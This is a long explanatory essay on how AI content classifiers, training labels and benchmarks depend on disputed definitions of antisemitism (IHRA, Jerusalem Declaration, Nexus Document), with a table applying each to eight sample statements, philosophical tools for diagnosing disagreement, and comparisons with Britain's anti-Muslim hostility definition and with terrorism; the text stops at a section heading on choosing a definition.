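# How AI systems should handle harm categories whose definitions are politically disputed

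## The rival definitions of antisemitism and where AI systems rely on one

People generally agree that antisemitism is prejudice, hostility or discrimination against Jews, but they disagree about where it begins, above all in speech about Israel and about Zionism, the movement for a Jewish state in the land of Israel. Several groups have written competing definitions to settle the matter. The best known is the *Working definition of antisemitism* (2016) from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. Dayan (2026), in *A General Framework for Defining Antisemitism*, calls it the most widely accepted in the Western world. Its two main rivals are *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (JDA, 2021), written by a group of scholars, and the Nexus Project's *The Nexus Document*, written by an American task force concerned mainly with speech about Israel.

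Companies that build AI systems run into the same dispute. They want their systems to detect antisemitic posts, refuse to write them and explain what is wrong with them, and each of those tasks requires a line between what is antisemitic and what is not. Antisemitism is one of many harm categories, which are named kinds of harmful content or conduct that a developer wants a system to recognise or avoid. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for the filters around its Gemini models, lists four that customers can adjust: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. It defines each in a single line. Hate speech, for instance, means "negative or harmful comments targeting identity and/or protected attributes". That definition does not help classify a sentence like "the State of Israel is a racist endeavour", so a person or a model still has to decide.

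### Four places where a system needs the boundary

The decision comes up in training labels, in content classifiers, in behaviour specifications and in benchmarks.

A definition of antisemitism can first enter an AI system through its training labels. Developers can teach a model to recognise antisemitism using examples that annotators have labelled according to a definition, and the labels pass on to the model whatever that definition includes or leaves out. One much-used collection holds 11,315 Twitter posts written between January 2019 and April 2023. Its annotators followed the IHRA definition and marked 1,953 of the posts, or 17 per cent, as antisemitic. Annotators using another definition would presumably have marked a different number. IHRA lists training AI tools among the ways researchers and civil society groups have used its definition.

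A content classifier is software that scores text against a category. Google's filters give each response two scores between 0 and 1 for every category, one for the probability that it is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. The customer picks the level at which the filter blocks a response. This choice makes the filter stricter or looser but doesn't settle what counts as harm, because a lower threshold only blocks more of what the classifier already tends to score as hateful.

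Researchers also use classifiers to measure how common antisemitism is. In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026) ran one on 125,718 Facebook and Telegram posts from the three months before and after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They found antisemitism about ten times as common on Telegram as on Facebook. This finding applies to antisemitism as defined in their codebook, which starts from the IHRA definition.

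When a chatbot is asked whether something is antisemitic, and neither the user nor the developer's published specification for the model's behaviour supplies a definition, it relies on what it learned in training, which serves as its default definition. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) asked eight open models to define antisemitism, and five cited the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition. Citing that definition did not ensure that a model applied it as the study's annotators did. All eight models flagged a post that accused Israel of supplying weapons for genocide and ethnic cleansing, but the annotators, using the IHRA definition, had marked it as not antisemitic because it criticised Israel's actions without invoking an antisemitic trope.

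The last place where AI systems rely on a definition is the benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. In *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, reported results from more than 25,000 chats with six models. It scored "anti-Jewish" and "anti-Zionist" content as separate subcategories of antisemitism, alongside a third category for extremism. The models did better at refuting the anti-Jewish material. Whether a low anti-Zionist score is a failure to recognise antisemitism depends on what the test-makers count as anti-Zionist, and experts disagree about this. The ADL holds that vilifying Zionism is a form of antisemitism. In Fortune's *Campus antisemitism really was that bad and it peaked in 2024* (2026), Aryeh Tuchman, who once led the ADL's Center on Extremism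 and now works at the Nexus Project, credited the ADL with genuine concern for the safety of American Jews and added that a lot of people would disagree with its approach.

### From a counting tool to the IHRA definition

The IHRA definition began as an aid to collecting statistics. In the early 2000s the European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia (EUMC), an EU agency in Vienna, wanted to compare antisemitic incidents across member states but could not, because each country counted them differently. EUMC's *Antisemitism* (2006) gives an example from Austria, where the official count for 2003 was 9 criminal offences but a non-governmental group recorded 134 incidents. The authorities looked only at far-right activity, while the group included everything that came to its notice.

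In March 2004 the EUMC reported that most member states had no operational definition of antisemitism, and that finding led to its *Working definition of antisemitism* (2005). The agency and the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe consulted Jewish organisations, including the European Jewish Congress, the American Jewish Committee and the ADL, as well as the historian Yehuda Bauer. The EUMC then sent the draft to its partner organisations in each country for comment. The replies were mostly favourable but proposed changes, and in May 2006 the EUMC was still describing the text as a draft and "work in progress".

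Sharansky (2004), in *3D Test of Anti-Semitism*, had already proposed a shorter test, which distinguishes antisemitism from legitimate criticism of Israel by three signs: demonization, double standards and delegitimization. Sharansky, then the Israeli minister responsible for monitoring antisemitism, wanted a test that diplomats could apply on the spot. Comparing Israelis to Nazis counts as demonization, singling Israel out for criticism while ignoring worse offenders is a double standard, and denying Israel's right to exist is delegitimization. The test has no clause about context, so it treats anything that meets one of the three descriptions as antisemitic.

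The EUMC covered much the same material more cautiously. UN Watch's *Prevention of Discrimination*, a statement the advocacy group submitted to the United Nations in July 2005, includes the full EUMC text. The EUMC text opens with its purpose, which is to help people identify incidents, collect data and enforce legislation. It then gives a definition and two lists of examples. The first list has six general examples, such as Holocaust denial and conspiracy myths, and the second, under its own heading, has five that concern the state of Israel.

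IHRA's committee on antisemitism recommended the earlier text in 2015, and its plenary in Bucharest adopted it on 26 May 2016 as a "non-legally binding working definition". IHRA counts 43 countries that have since adopted or endorsed it. Kenneth Stern, who helped draft the original, objects to giving it legal force. The Antisemitism Policy Trust, a British charity, says the two versions are nearly identical, except that IHRA reworded and moved up some passages around the examples.

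IHRA made small changes to the EUMC version. It merged the two lists of examples into one list of eleven. The EUMC version reminded readers to consider the overall context at the start of each list, including the one about Israel, while the IHRA version does so only once. IHRA also moved the assurance that ordinary criticism of Israel is not antisemitic, which had followed the Israel examples, to before all eleven.

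The core of the definition describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". Its targets can be Jewish or non-Jewish people, their property, and Jewish community institutions and religious facilities. This wording leaves the kind of perception unspecified, so anyone classifying posts has to rely mostly on the eleven examples that follow. According to the sentence that introduces them, contemporary examples of antisemitism "could, taking into account the overall context, include, but are not limited to" these eleven. Whether a statement matches an example therefore does not by itself determine whether it is antisemitic. The definition also states that criticism of Israel similar to the criticism other countries receive "cannot be regarded as antisemitic".

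Patel and colleagues note that some readers find this assurance hard to reconcile with the example about calling Israel's existence racist. IHRA's supporters can reply that the definition is hedged deliberately, so that it draws attention to forms that hostility to Jews often takes today, including hostility to Israel as a Jewish collective, but leaves the verdict to someone who can see the whole case. The definition also gives organisations that track incidents in several countries a shared vocabulary, which the EUMC had lacked.

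### The Jerusalem Declaration

Scholars of antisemitism, the Holocaust, Jewish history and the Middle East wrote the JDA in response to the IHRA definition. They drafted it in online workshops that began in June 2020, under the auspices of the Van Leer Jerusalem Institute, and launched it on 25 March 2021 with 210 signatories. More than 400 people have now signed it. Its eight coordinators included the historians David Feldman and Amos Goldberg and the philosopher Brian Klug.

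*The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (JDA) argues in its preamble that the IHRA text is unclear and open to very different readings, and that the resulting disputes weaken the fight against antisemitism. It also objects that seven of IHRA's eleven examples concern Israel. (The count is right if it includes the five from the EUMC's second list and the two general examples that mention Israel, on inventing the Holocaust and on dual loyalty.) The JDA aims to strengthen the fight against antisemitism and to protect open debate about the future of Israel and Palestine. Its signatories offer it as a substitute for the IHRA text, or as a guide to interpreting that text for institutions that have already adopted it. They do not want anyone to turn the JDA into law or a hate speech code.

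The definition itself is one sentence. It describes antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews", and it extends this to institutions that people target for being Jewish. Fifteen guidelines follow. Guidelines 1 to 5 are general and cover conspiracy myths, coded language and Holocaust denial. Guidelines 6 to 10 give examples about Israel and Palestine that are antisemitic "on the face of it", and guidelines 11 to 15 give examples that, on the face of it, are not. IHRA has only its one sentence about criticism of Israel to set against this last group. According to the JDA's authors, the following are not antisemitic on their face:

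- supporting the Palestinian demand for justice and full rights (guideline 11);
- criticising or opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism, or arguing for one state, two states or some other arrangement with full equality for everyone who lives there (12);
- evidence-based criticism of Israel as a state, including its founding principles, and comparisons with settler-colonialism or apartheid (13);
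- boycotts, divestment and sanctions (14);
- criticism that some people find excessive or see as a double standard (15).

Guidelines 14 and 15, and guideline 13 where it discusses comparisons, use the qualifier "in and of itself" or "in and of themselves" when they say something is not antisemitic. A particular boycott can therefore still be antisemitic, and the reader returns to the general guidelines to judge whether it is. The preamble says that context can include the intention behind an utterance, a pattern of speech over time, and even the speaker's identity. Hostility to Israel might express hatred of Jews, or it might be what a Palestinian feels because of how Israeli policy has affected them.

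### The Nexus Document

The third text, the Nexus Document, came out of American politics. A task force of fourteen authors, first hosted at the University of Southern California and now affiliated with Bard College, explained its reasoning in the longer *Nexus White Paper* (Back, Beller and colleagues, 2020) and condensed it into the document in February 2021. The Nexus Project updated it in June 2024. The document is addressed to policymakers and community leaders, and its authors, like IHRA's and the JDA's, did not intend it as a legal text.

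Its core definition is in one way the widest of the three, because it covers "anti-Jewish beliefs, attitudes, actions or systemic conditions". A set of rules that keeps Jews from taking part in public life as equals can therefore be antisemitic even if nobody involved dislikes Jews. Back and colleagues say explicitly that a person can behave antisemitically without holding prejudiced attitudes. They ask readers to apply the same standard in cases involving Israel as they would to antisemitic behaviour anywhere else. Nine points then describe what is antisemitic, and five describe what is not.

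Under the document, motive often determines what counts as antisemitic. Treating Israel differently solely because it is a Jewish state is antisemitic. Disproportionate attention to Israel is not proof of antisemitism on its own, because people may have other reasons for it. Some care more about Israel than about other countries, and some are Americans who notice that it receives about $4 billion of their government's aid. Opposing Zionism need not be antisemitic either, since a person may oppose nationalism in general or may have lost a home when the state was created. But demanding that Jews alone give up the right to self-determination is antisemitic. Dayan describes the document as a liberal middle course between IHRA and the JDA, which is fair on this last point because the JDA has no guideline on a Jewish right to self-determination as such.

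### Eight statements under three definitions

The table applies all three texts to the same eight statements, because labels like "broad" and "narrow" leave out most of what a developer needs to know. "Listed" means that a statement fits one of IHRA's eleven examples and so *could* be antisemitic, depending on the overall context. The numbers refer to IHRA's examples, the JDA's guidelines and the points under "What Is Antisemitic?" in the Nexus Document.

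| Statement | IHRA definition | JDA | Nexus Project's document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Jews control the banks." | Listed (2) | Antisemitic (2) | Antisemitic under the core definition; the points mention such myths only in connection with Israel (3) |
| 2. "The synagogue in our town is to blame for what Israel is doing." | Listed (11) | Antisemitic on its face (7) | Antisemitic (3, 4) |
| 3. "The State of Israel is a racist endeavour." | Listed, in almost these words (7) | Phrase absent. Evidence-based criticism of founding principles is not antisemitic on its face (13); denying Jews in Israel the right to live there as equals is (10) | Phrase absent. Harsh criticism is not antisemitic as such; denying self-determination to Jews because they are Jews is (7, 8) |
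| 4. "Israel is doing to the Palestinians what the Nazis did to the Jews." | Listed (10) | Silent on Nazi comparisons; left to context (4, 13) | Silent on Nazi comparisons; left to context |
| 5. "Boycott Israel until it changes its policies." | Silent on boycotts | Not antisemitic in itself (14) | Not antisemitic as such; context can change that |
| 6. "Zionism is a form of nationalism, and I oppose it." | Silent on Zionism by name | Not antisemitic on its face (12) | Not necessarily antisemitic |
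| 7. "Israel's army must never kill a civilian, though I do not ask that of other democracies." | Listed (8) | Not antisemitic in itself (15) | Depends on the reason; antisemitic if solely because Israel is a Jewish state (9) |
| 8. A newspaper reports that a man shouted a slur at worshippers, and prints the slur. | Silent on quotation; left to context | Silent on quotation; left to context | Silent on quotation; left to context |

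### Agreed and disputed cases

All three definitions classify statements 1, 2 and 8 the same way, though this is less obvious for statement 8. None of the definitions has a rule about quotation, but each defines antisemitism by a certain perception of Jews, hostility to them or harm done to them, and none of these is present when a reporter prints a slur to record what happened.

Models can misclassify a post even when people agree on the answer. Patel and colleagues examined 260 posts that all eight of their models had got wrong, and a quarter were quotations or news-style posts. These made up most of the cases in which the models missed something the annotators had called antisemitic. One reported that the broadcaster France 24 had dismissed a Palestinian journalist, but clearly took the journalist's side, so real posts do not always separate reporting from opinion as neatly as statement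 8 does. Wiedemann and Wehrend tried giving the models the name of the account behind each post. A model that knows a post comes from the *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a German Jewish weekly, should not mistake its reports on antisemitism for antisemitism. They write that adding the names drastically reduced false positives, but the improvement in their figures is modest. For Gemma 4 31B, their best model, the share of flagged posts that really were antisemitic was 87 per cent without the names and 86 per cent with them.

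Statements 3, 4 and 7 are disputed cases. IHRA lists all three, and neither rival definition treats any of them as antisemitic on the words alone. Yet the texts contradict each other less than their supporters do, since "this could be antisemitic, given the context" and "this is not antisemitic in itself" can both be true of one sentence. A reader who follows IHRA starts out suspecting antisemitism and may drop the suspicion after considering the context, while a reader who follows the JDA suspects it only if the context gives a reason to. If both knew the speaker's history and purpose, they might often agree. An annotator or classifier labeling a single post rarely has that information, so the label follows from the definition's starting assumption.

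A common reason for choosing IHRA is that the JDA's distinctions depend on context and intent, which a post's text usually does not reveal. Wiedemann and Wehrend preferred IHRA partly for this reason. But IHRA's context clause creates the same difficulty, and its eleven examples look easier to apply only if the coder ignores the clause or writes extra rules to replace it. Wiedemann and Wehrend wrote such rules, defining 26 categories with examples of what falls inside and outside each.

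Two careful annotators who both follow IHRA could label Statement 3 differently. IHRA gives the claim that the existence of "a State of Israel" is racist as an example of denying Jews self-determination, but a person who calls the present state racist and wants it reformed may not be denying that right.

The dispute over statements 5 and 6 is as much between readings of IHRA as between IHRA and its rivals. IHRA's text mentions neither boycotts nor Zionism. A strict reader will find no example that fits and will agree with the JDA and Nexus. A broader reader will apply the example on double standards to the boycott, and the one on self-determination to opposition to Zionism. The JDA and Nexus texts are explicit. The JDA calls boycotts a commonplace form of political protest against states, and the Nexus Project's *Boycott, Divestment, and Sanctions (BDS)* adds that people join them for many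 political, economic and ethical reasons, so taking part is not in itself evidence of antisemitism. Both statements belong with the disputed cases because the broader reading of IHRA has influential adherents.

The definitions agree more than the eight statements suggest, since five of the eight are disputed but the set leans towards contentious cases. Eight of IHRA's eleven examples have a reasonably close counterpart in the JDA's guidelines, including four of the seven that mention Israel: blaming Jews collectively for what Israel does, suspecting them of dual loyalty, applying old antisemitic symbols and images to Israel and, a looser match, alleging that the Holocaust was invented or exaggerated. The other three examples underlie statements 3, 4 and 7. The JDA and the Nexus Document also cover conduct that is absent from IHRA's examples. The JDA's guideline 8 makes it antisemitic to require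 people to condemn Israel publicly because they are Jewish, and the Nexus Document condemns denying someone's Jewishness for holding the "wrong" view of Israel.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) uses the overlap between the IHRA and JDA definitions. Its data come from a database of incidents at American colleges kept by the AMCHA Initiative, a group that monitors campus antisemitism. AMCHA sorts incidents into twelve types. The researchers kept the nine they judged antisemitic under both definitions, from physical assault and vandalism to historical tropes, and dropped denial of Jewish self-determination, demonization of Israel and boycott activity. They included any incident with at least one of the nine labels. That left 4,410 reports from ten years, which is enough to train and test models on the types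 both definitions cover.

This agreement is only between definitions, though, and AMCHA still decided how to label particular incidents. Two people can accept that calls to wipe out Jews are antisemitic and still disagree about whether a given chant was such a call. A high score on these reports is also very weak evidence of how a model would handle statements 3 to 7.

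## Finding out what the disagreement is about

Suppose two annotators read statement 3, "The State of Israel is a racist endeavour", and only one labels it antisemitic. The labels do not show why the annotators disagree. One may have imagined a neo-Nazi as the speaker and the other a human rights lawyer. They may mean different things by "antisemitic", or mean the same thing but apply slightly different thresholds. One may have assumed the labels were for an archive of incidents, and the other that they were for a filter that deletes posts. Or they may care about different things, such as the safety of Jews and the freedom to argue about a state.

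A developer should find out what kind of disagreement it is before changing the definition, the guidelines or the model, because a remedy for one kind usually does little for the others. More information about the speaker will not settle a disagreement over values. A more detailed definition helps when the borders are vague, but people with different values will just argue over how to word it. The table lists five sources of disagreement, in a sensible order for checking them.

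| Source | Question to ask the two sides | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Would you agree if you knew what the speaker meant and what effect the words had? | Context and evidence |
| Meanings | Can you say what you disagree about without using the word? | Separate names for separate ideas |
| Vague borders | Do you agree about the clear cases on either side? | Worked examples, or a label for unclear cases |
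| Purposes | Would you still choose this label if it had a different consequence? | Different definitions for different uses |
| Values | What do you still disagree about after all that? | Someone has to choose, and say so |

Most disputes mix several of these. Values come last because the other four are easy to mistake for a clash of values and take less effort to deal with.

### Start with the facts

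A simple check is to add the missing facts about the speaker and ask the annotators again. In one version, the person who wrote statement 3 has spent years posting about Jewish bankers. In another, the writer objects to every state that an ethnic group founded for itself, and names several. If the annotators agree about both versions, they had probably made different guesses about the speaker rather than disagreed about what counts as antisemitism.

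People with very different beliefs could have written statement 3. In *Defending the JDA*, Ullrich, a sociologist who helped draft the JDA, lists anarchists and communists who hope for universal liberation, and Orthodox Jews who believe that only God can bring about a new Israel. Ullrich also cites research showing that modern antisemites have long thought Jews incapable of forming a productive political community, and considers anyone who opposes Israel for that reason plainly antisemitic.

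The reasons a speaker gives are also evidence. In *Who's Afraid of Defining Antisemitism?*, the historian Penslar (2022) describes working as an expert witness in Canadian prosecutions for the wilful promotion of hatred, where the material always mentioned Israel. He found it hard to use the whole IHRA definition in court because it does not make clear whether hostile but accurate statements about Israel are antisemitic. He found it easier to separate conspiratorial fantasy from claims with a basis in fact. By that test, statement 3 looks different if the writer goes on to discuss land law than if they describe a plot. The test is better at identifying fantasy than at ruling out antisemitism, because a person who hates Jews can also quote accurate facts.

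Effects are harder to establish than motives. Finding out whether a sentence frightens Jewish students takes research, and the answer may depend on where they read it. But some people think only the speaker's attitude can make a statement antisemitic, and they will not change their label whatever the research finds. They disagree with people who count effects about what the word means.

### Take the word away

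In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means, and he gives a method for finding such disputes. He starts with a puzzle from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People who agree about every movement can still argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, because "go round" can mean passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, or passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

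Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word. The parties then look for a part of their original disagreement that they can state without the word and that isn't itself just about words. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about more than the word. If they can't, it was probably verbal. Chalmers makes an exception for words so basic that nobody could state the issue without them. "Good" might be one, in a language with no other moral terms.

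If people arguing about statement 3 can't use the word "antisemitic", they may still disagree about whether Jews as a people have a right to a state, whether the speaker wants Jewish Israelis to lose rights, or whether such sentences make Jews elsewhere less safe. So the dispute is often more than verbal, though it can still be verbal for a particular pair of people. Chalmers stresses that this depends on what the two already agree about and can't be determined from the sentence alone.

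The test is worth repeating on the other loaded words. "Racist" might refer to what a state's founders believed or to how its laws treat citizens today. "Self-determination", which IHRA uses in the example that matches statement 3, is also ambiguous. Penslar objects that the example equates self-determination with statehood, although two peoples could each exercise it within one binational state. Penslar adds that people call other countries racist too, so IHRA's assurance about ordinary criticism should cover this case. A supporter of IHRA can reply that people who call the United States structurally racist rarely mean that it should not exist, and that the example is about Israel's existence. Both arguments depend on what "racist endeavour" means, so annotators need to settle that before they can apply the example.

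For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered terms, one for each meaning. "Antisemitism₁" could mean hostility to Jews as Jews, and "antisemitism₂" could also include denying Jews a state, whatever the motive. Two annotators might then agree that the land-law version of statement 3 is antisemitic₂ but not antisemitic₁. If they still disagree, they know the disagreement is about whether a platform should remove the statement.

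Vague borders need a different check, which is to change the sentence a little at a time:

- "Israel's government has passed racist laws."
- "Israel's founding principles were racist."
- "The State of Israel is a racist endeavour."
- "The State of Israel is a racist endeavour and must cease to exist."
- "The State of Israel is a racist endeavour and its Jews must leave."

Two people who share a concept will probably agree about the top and bottom of this list. If their answers change at adjacent sentences, an extra rule or a few worked examples may be enough to settle the difference. If one person's answer changes at the second sentence and the other's only at the last, they probably have different concepts or values, and extra rules will hide that disagreement without resolving it.

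### Ask what the label is for

Even people who agree about the facts and understand each other's words may want a definition for different purposes. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguishes three ways of answering a question like "What is gender?" In a conceptual inquiry, we try to spell out the concept people already have. In a descriptive inquiry, we look at the things people apply the word to and ask what kind, if any, those things belong to. In an analytical inquiry, we start with what people need the concept for and look for the one that would best meet that need. Haslanger takes the analytical approach and defines gender and race in ways meant to help fight injustice. She says explicitly that other purposes could justify other definitions.

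Much of the argument over antisemitism mixes these inquiries. A person who points out that most people don't use the word for statement 3 is making a conceptual point, and someone who traces a historical link between hatred of Jews and hatred of Israel is making a descriptive one. Neither has shown which definition a content filter should use. *Defining antisemitism*, a draft article that applies the philosopher David Hitchcock's work on definition, similarly distinguishes between reporting how people use a word, stipulating a meaning and advocating one. A report is true or false, a stipulation can only be wise or unwise, and advocacy is a recommendation. The article treats both the IHRA definition and the JDA as advocacy, and recommends the JDA.

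On Haslanger's approach, people may reasonably classify statement 3 differently for different purposes. A group that monitors incidents might record it for a person to review, because checking a wrongly included post takes a few minutes, while missing a relevant post could hide a trend. There is reason to use a narrower definition in a filter that deletes posts without review. Penslar similarly complains that people now use the IHRA definition, a data-collection tool, to restrict speech. A defender can answer that a tool may work well for purposes its makers did not have in mind, but somebody then has to show that this one does.

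Haslanger also asks when it is legitimate to keep an ordinary word for a revised concept. Her semantic condition requires the word to keep its central functions, for example by still helping to explain a core set of the things people used it to describe. Her political condition is looser and covers the goals, the intended and unintended effects, the setting and whether the underlying values are justified. The political condition is the difficult one here. A monitoring group may record statement 3 only "for counting purposes", but once it publishes the total, readers will see a count of antisemitic incidents and react to the word.

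### Values, and the fight over the word

*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes a policy debate about whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker follows the United Nations, which counts severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to punish or to get information. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Each speaker's claim is true in their own sense of the word, but they still disagree about how "torture" should be used in a debate about how to treat prisoners. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, an argument about how people should use a word that the speakers conduct by using it.

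In 1938, Charles Stevenson wrote about "persuasive definitions", which give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but leave its emotional force roughly unchanged, in order to change people's attitudes. In his example, a community admires "culture", meaning wide reading and knowledge of the arts. Then someone announces that the "real" meaning of culture is imaginative sensitivity, hoping people will admire that instead. The words "real" and "true" are common signs of a persuasive definition. Stevenson did not think such definitions were always illegitimate, and calling a definition persuasive does not refute it.

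The dispute over statement 3 involves two words with this kind of force. The speaker calls a state "racist", and a critic calls the speaker "antisemitic". Each side can accuse the other of persuasive definition. Opponents of a broad definition say it uses people's horror at antisemitism to discredit a political opinion. Its supporters say a narrow definition spares a current form of antisemitism the condemnation that older forms get. A developer can find out how much of a dispute is about stigma by offering a less charged name. Suppose a platform treated statement 3 as before but filed it under "attacks on a state's legitimacy". Anyone who still objects cares about the word as well as the treatment.

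That does not make the dispute trivial or mean that the sides are merely bargaining. In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast accepts that some value disputes are about words. Plunkett and Sundell have speakers choose the best use of a word based on its existing social role, but Rast argues that this gets the justification backwards. The objection has some force here, since most people who call statement 3 antisemitic believe the stigma fits because the statement resembles other antisemitism. Rast also proposes that general terms have a core meaning, the least that speakers must share to coordinate. For antisemitism, the agreed cases are a fair guide to that core.

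Why does the argument continue among people who share the core? Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, thought that some disputes have no end even though everyone in them argues sensibly. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. To explain them he invented a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no referees, in which the title belongs to whoever plays best. One team bowls fast and another bowls straight. Both learned from the same admired predecessors, who did both, and nothing in the predecessors' play settles which quality matters more. Gallie gives seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

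1. The word appraises, by crediting something with value.
2. The valued thing is complex.
3. People can reasonably rank its parts in different orders.
4. It can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All sides derive their use from an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. Competition between the uses plausibly helps to sustain or develop what was valuable in the exemplar.

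Antisemitism fits most of these, but Gallie was writing about words of praise. Because antisemitism is a term of condemnation, its exemplar has to be something everyone condemns, such as the Nazi persecution of the Jews. People who agree completely about that history can rank its lessons differently. One person may conclude that Jews are in danger without a state of their own, and hear statement 3 as an attack on their protection. Another may conclude that any state built around one people endangers the others who live there, and hear the statement as a warning. Learning more about the speaker will not settle which lesson matters more.

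Only the last condition is in doubt. Ullrich complains that the public debate is mostly about what the definitions stand for politically and pays too little attention to how they differ, and Penslar says that critics on both sides treat it as a zero-sum game. But the competition has also produced some clarity, including the JDA's explicit treatment of boycotts. Gallie had similar doubts about democracy, fearing that competition might only intensify the conflict. He still thought that an argument could have logical force for people it failed to convert. If whoever wrote statement 3 turns out to say the same about a dozen other states, that should carry some weight even with a reader who still calls the statement antisemitic.

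### Can anyone manufacture a controversy?

If disagreement is enough to make a category disputed, anyone can make one disputed. A group that wants its posts to stay online could write a definition that excludes them, collect signatures and demand that developers treat the question as open. Holocaust deniers have used much the same approach for decades, presenting themselves as one side of a debate.

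The encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept* reports Clarke's distinction between "contested" and "contestable" concepts. Calling a concept contested means only that people dispute it, while calling it contestable means that something in the concept helps to cause the dispute. Developers need evidence that a concept is contestable. The number of people on each side, the age of the dispute and the support of a government are all poor evidence of this, because an organised campaign can supply them.

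Chalmers's test does not help much either. Ban "antisemitic" from an argument with a Holocaust denier and a substantive disagreement remains, about whether Nazi Germany murdered some six million Jews. A false claim about history is as substantive as a true one. Gallie's conditions do better, although he meant the last two to separate contested concepts from confused ones and was not writing about bad faith. Together with the check on facts, they suggest four questions:

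- **Has evidence already settled what remains?** The Holocaust is among the best-documented events in history. No document could show whether a people's right to self-determination has to include a state.
- **Do the parties accept the same central examples?** People on both sides of statement 3 do. A denier rejects the event that others treat as the central example.
- **Can each side say what would change its verdict?** Someone who thinks statement 3 antisemitic can often name a speaker or context that would make it less so. Deniers typically dismiss new evidence as part of the fabrication.
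- **Do they apply the same standard elsewhere?** A denier who accepts wartime records and testimony about other massacres, but not about this one, is making an exception for Jews.

Holocaust denial fails all four tests, and the IHRA and JDA definitions both treat it as antisemitic. The question in Statement 3 passes the tests, even though some of the people who argue about it would not.

Requiring everyone to accept the central examples favours whoever chose them, and a minority may be right that the majority has left something out. Rejecting those examples should therefore not be enough on its own to dismiss a dispute, but contradicting settled evidence should be. Each claim should also be judged separately, because a person can raise a real question about Zionism and a fake one about Jewish bankers in the same post, and the first does not make the second legitimate.

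### Anti-Muslim hostility

Britain is a recent comparison. Reuters' *UK sets new definition of anti-Muslim hostility* (2026) describes years of political deadlock over how to define hatred of Muslims without shutting down debate about Islamist extremism. Police in England and Wales recorded almost 4,500 hate crimes against Muslims in the year to March 2025, nearly half of all religious hate crimes. The government appointed a working group in 2025 and adopted a definition of "anti-Muslim hostility" on 10 March 2026. The definition is non-statutory, so it has no legal force of its own, according to the communities ministry's *Anti-Muslim Hostility Definition* (MHCLG, 2026).

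The government will refer to the definition when it develops policy. LBC reports that the government says the text is not a summary of criminal law and does not change what is a crime. The wording relies heavily on intent. Islam Channel's *UK government introduces new definition of anti-Muslim hate, plans to appoint adviser* quotes the opening clause, which covers "intentionally engaging in, assisting or encouraging criminal acts" against Muslims. Another clause, quoted in Middle East Eye's report, covers unlawful discrimination "intended to disadvantage Muslims in public and economic life". An annotator who sees a single post will often have to guess at intent, as with statement 3.

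The government also ran something close to Chalmers's test by leaving the word "Islamophobia" out of its definition. Noon Post's *Britain's Definition of "Anti-Muslim Hatred"* (2026) explains that supporters of the word think it captures the racial and structural side of the hostility, while critics fear that it protects a religion from criticism. Dropping the word did not end the dispute, which suggests that the disagreement was about more than the word. Javed (2026), in *'Anti-Muslim hostility' definition falls short, say senior Muslim figures*, reports that the Islamophobia Response Unit will not adopt the new text because it concentrates on intent and hostility and leaves out racism. Middle East Eye understands that the working group itself disagreed about mentioning race. Evangelical Times' *Government publishes controversial 'Islamophobia' definition, to the dismay of free speech supporters*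 (2026) reports the opposite complaint, that the definition could hinder criticism of Islamic beliefs. Meer (2026), in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, argues that the definition is an improvement but should go further.

The structure is much the same as in the antisemitism case. Almost everyone agrees about attacks on people for being Muslim, but people disagree about criticism of something many Muslims hold dear. "Islam is a sexist religion" raises many of the same questions as statement 3: what the speaker meant, whether the target is a set of ideas or the people who hold them, and what will happen to the post. The answers may differ because Israel is a state with an army and a government, while Islam is a religion. A rule about fair criticism of one therefore cannot simply be copied to the other.

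### Terrorism

Chalmers gives "terrorism" and "torture" as examples of words whose meanings a philosopher could separate without ending the practical dispute, because a community's decision to apply such a word to an act can greatly change attitudes to it. If an armed group bombs a barracks and kills twelve soldiers, two people can agree about the bomb, the dead and the group's demands, and still disagree about whether it was terrorism. If they stop using the word, they may find that they disagree about whether soldiers are legitimate targets, or whether the group's cause justified violence. Purposes matter too, since a government that wants to freeze the group's bank accounts and an editor who wants a neutral headline have different uses for the label.

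Terrorism therefore shares with antisemitism the stigma, the agreed core and the dependence on purpose, but mostly not the search for a hidden attitude towards a group. Armed groups often announce their political aims, whereas the writer of statement 3 may not make their attitude clear. Extra context about the speaker can resolve many arguments over antisemitism but will resolve fewer over terrorism, so people labelling material about terrorism will reach questions of purpose and value sooner.

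## Deciding whose definition to use

Two annotators may still disagree about statement 3, "The State of Israel is a racist endeavour", after they have settled the facts, the words and the purpose. Someone then has to choose a definition. A developer could follow the definition that governments have adopted, the understanding of the people affected by the harm, or the judgement of scholars. It could also act only on what all the definitions share, set up a fair public procedure, or leave the choice to whoever deploys or uses the system.

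### The definition governments have adopted

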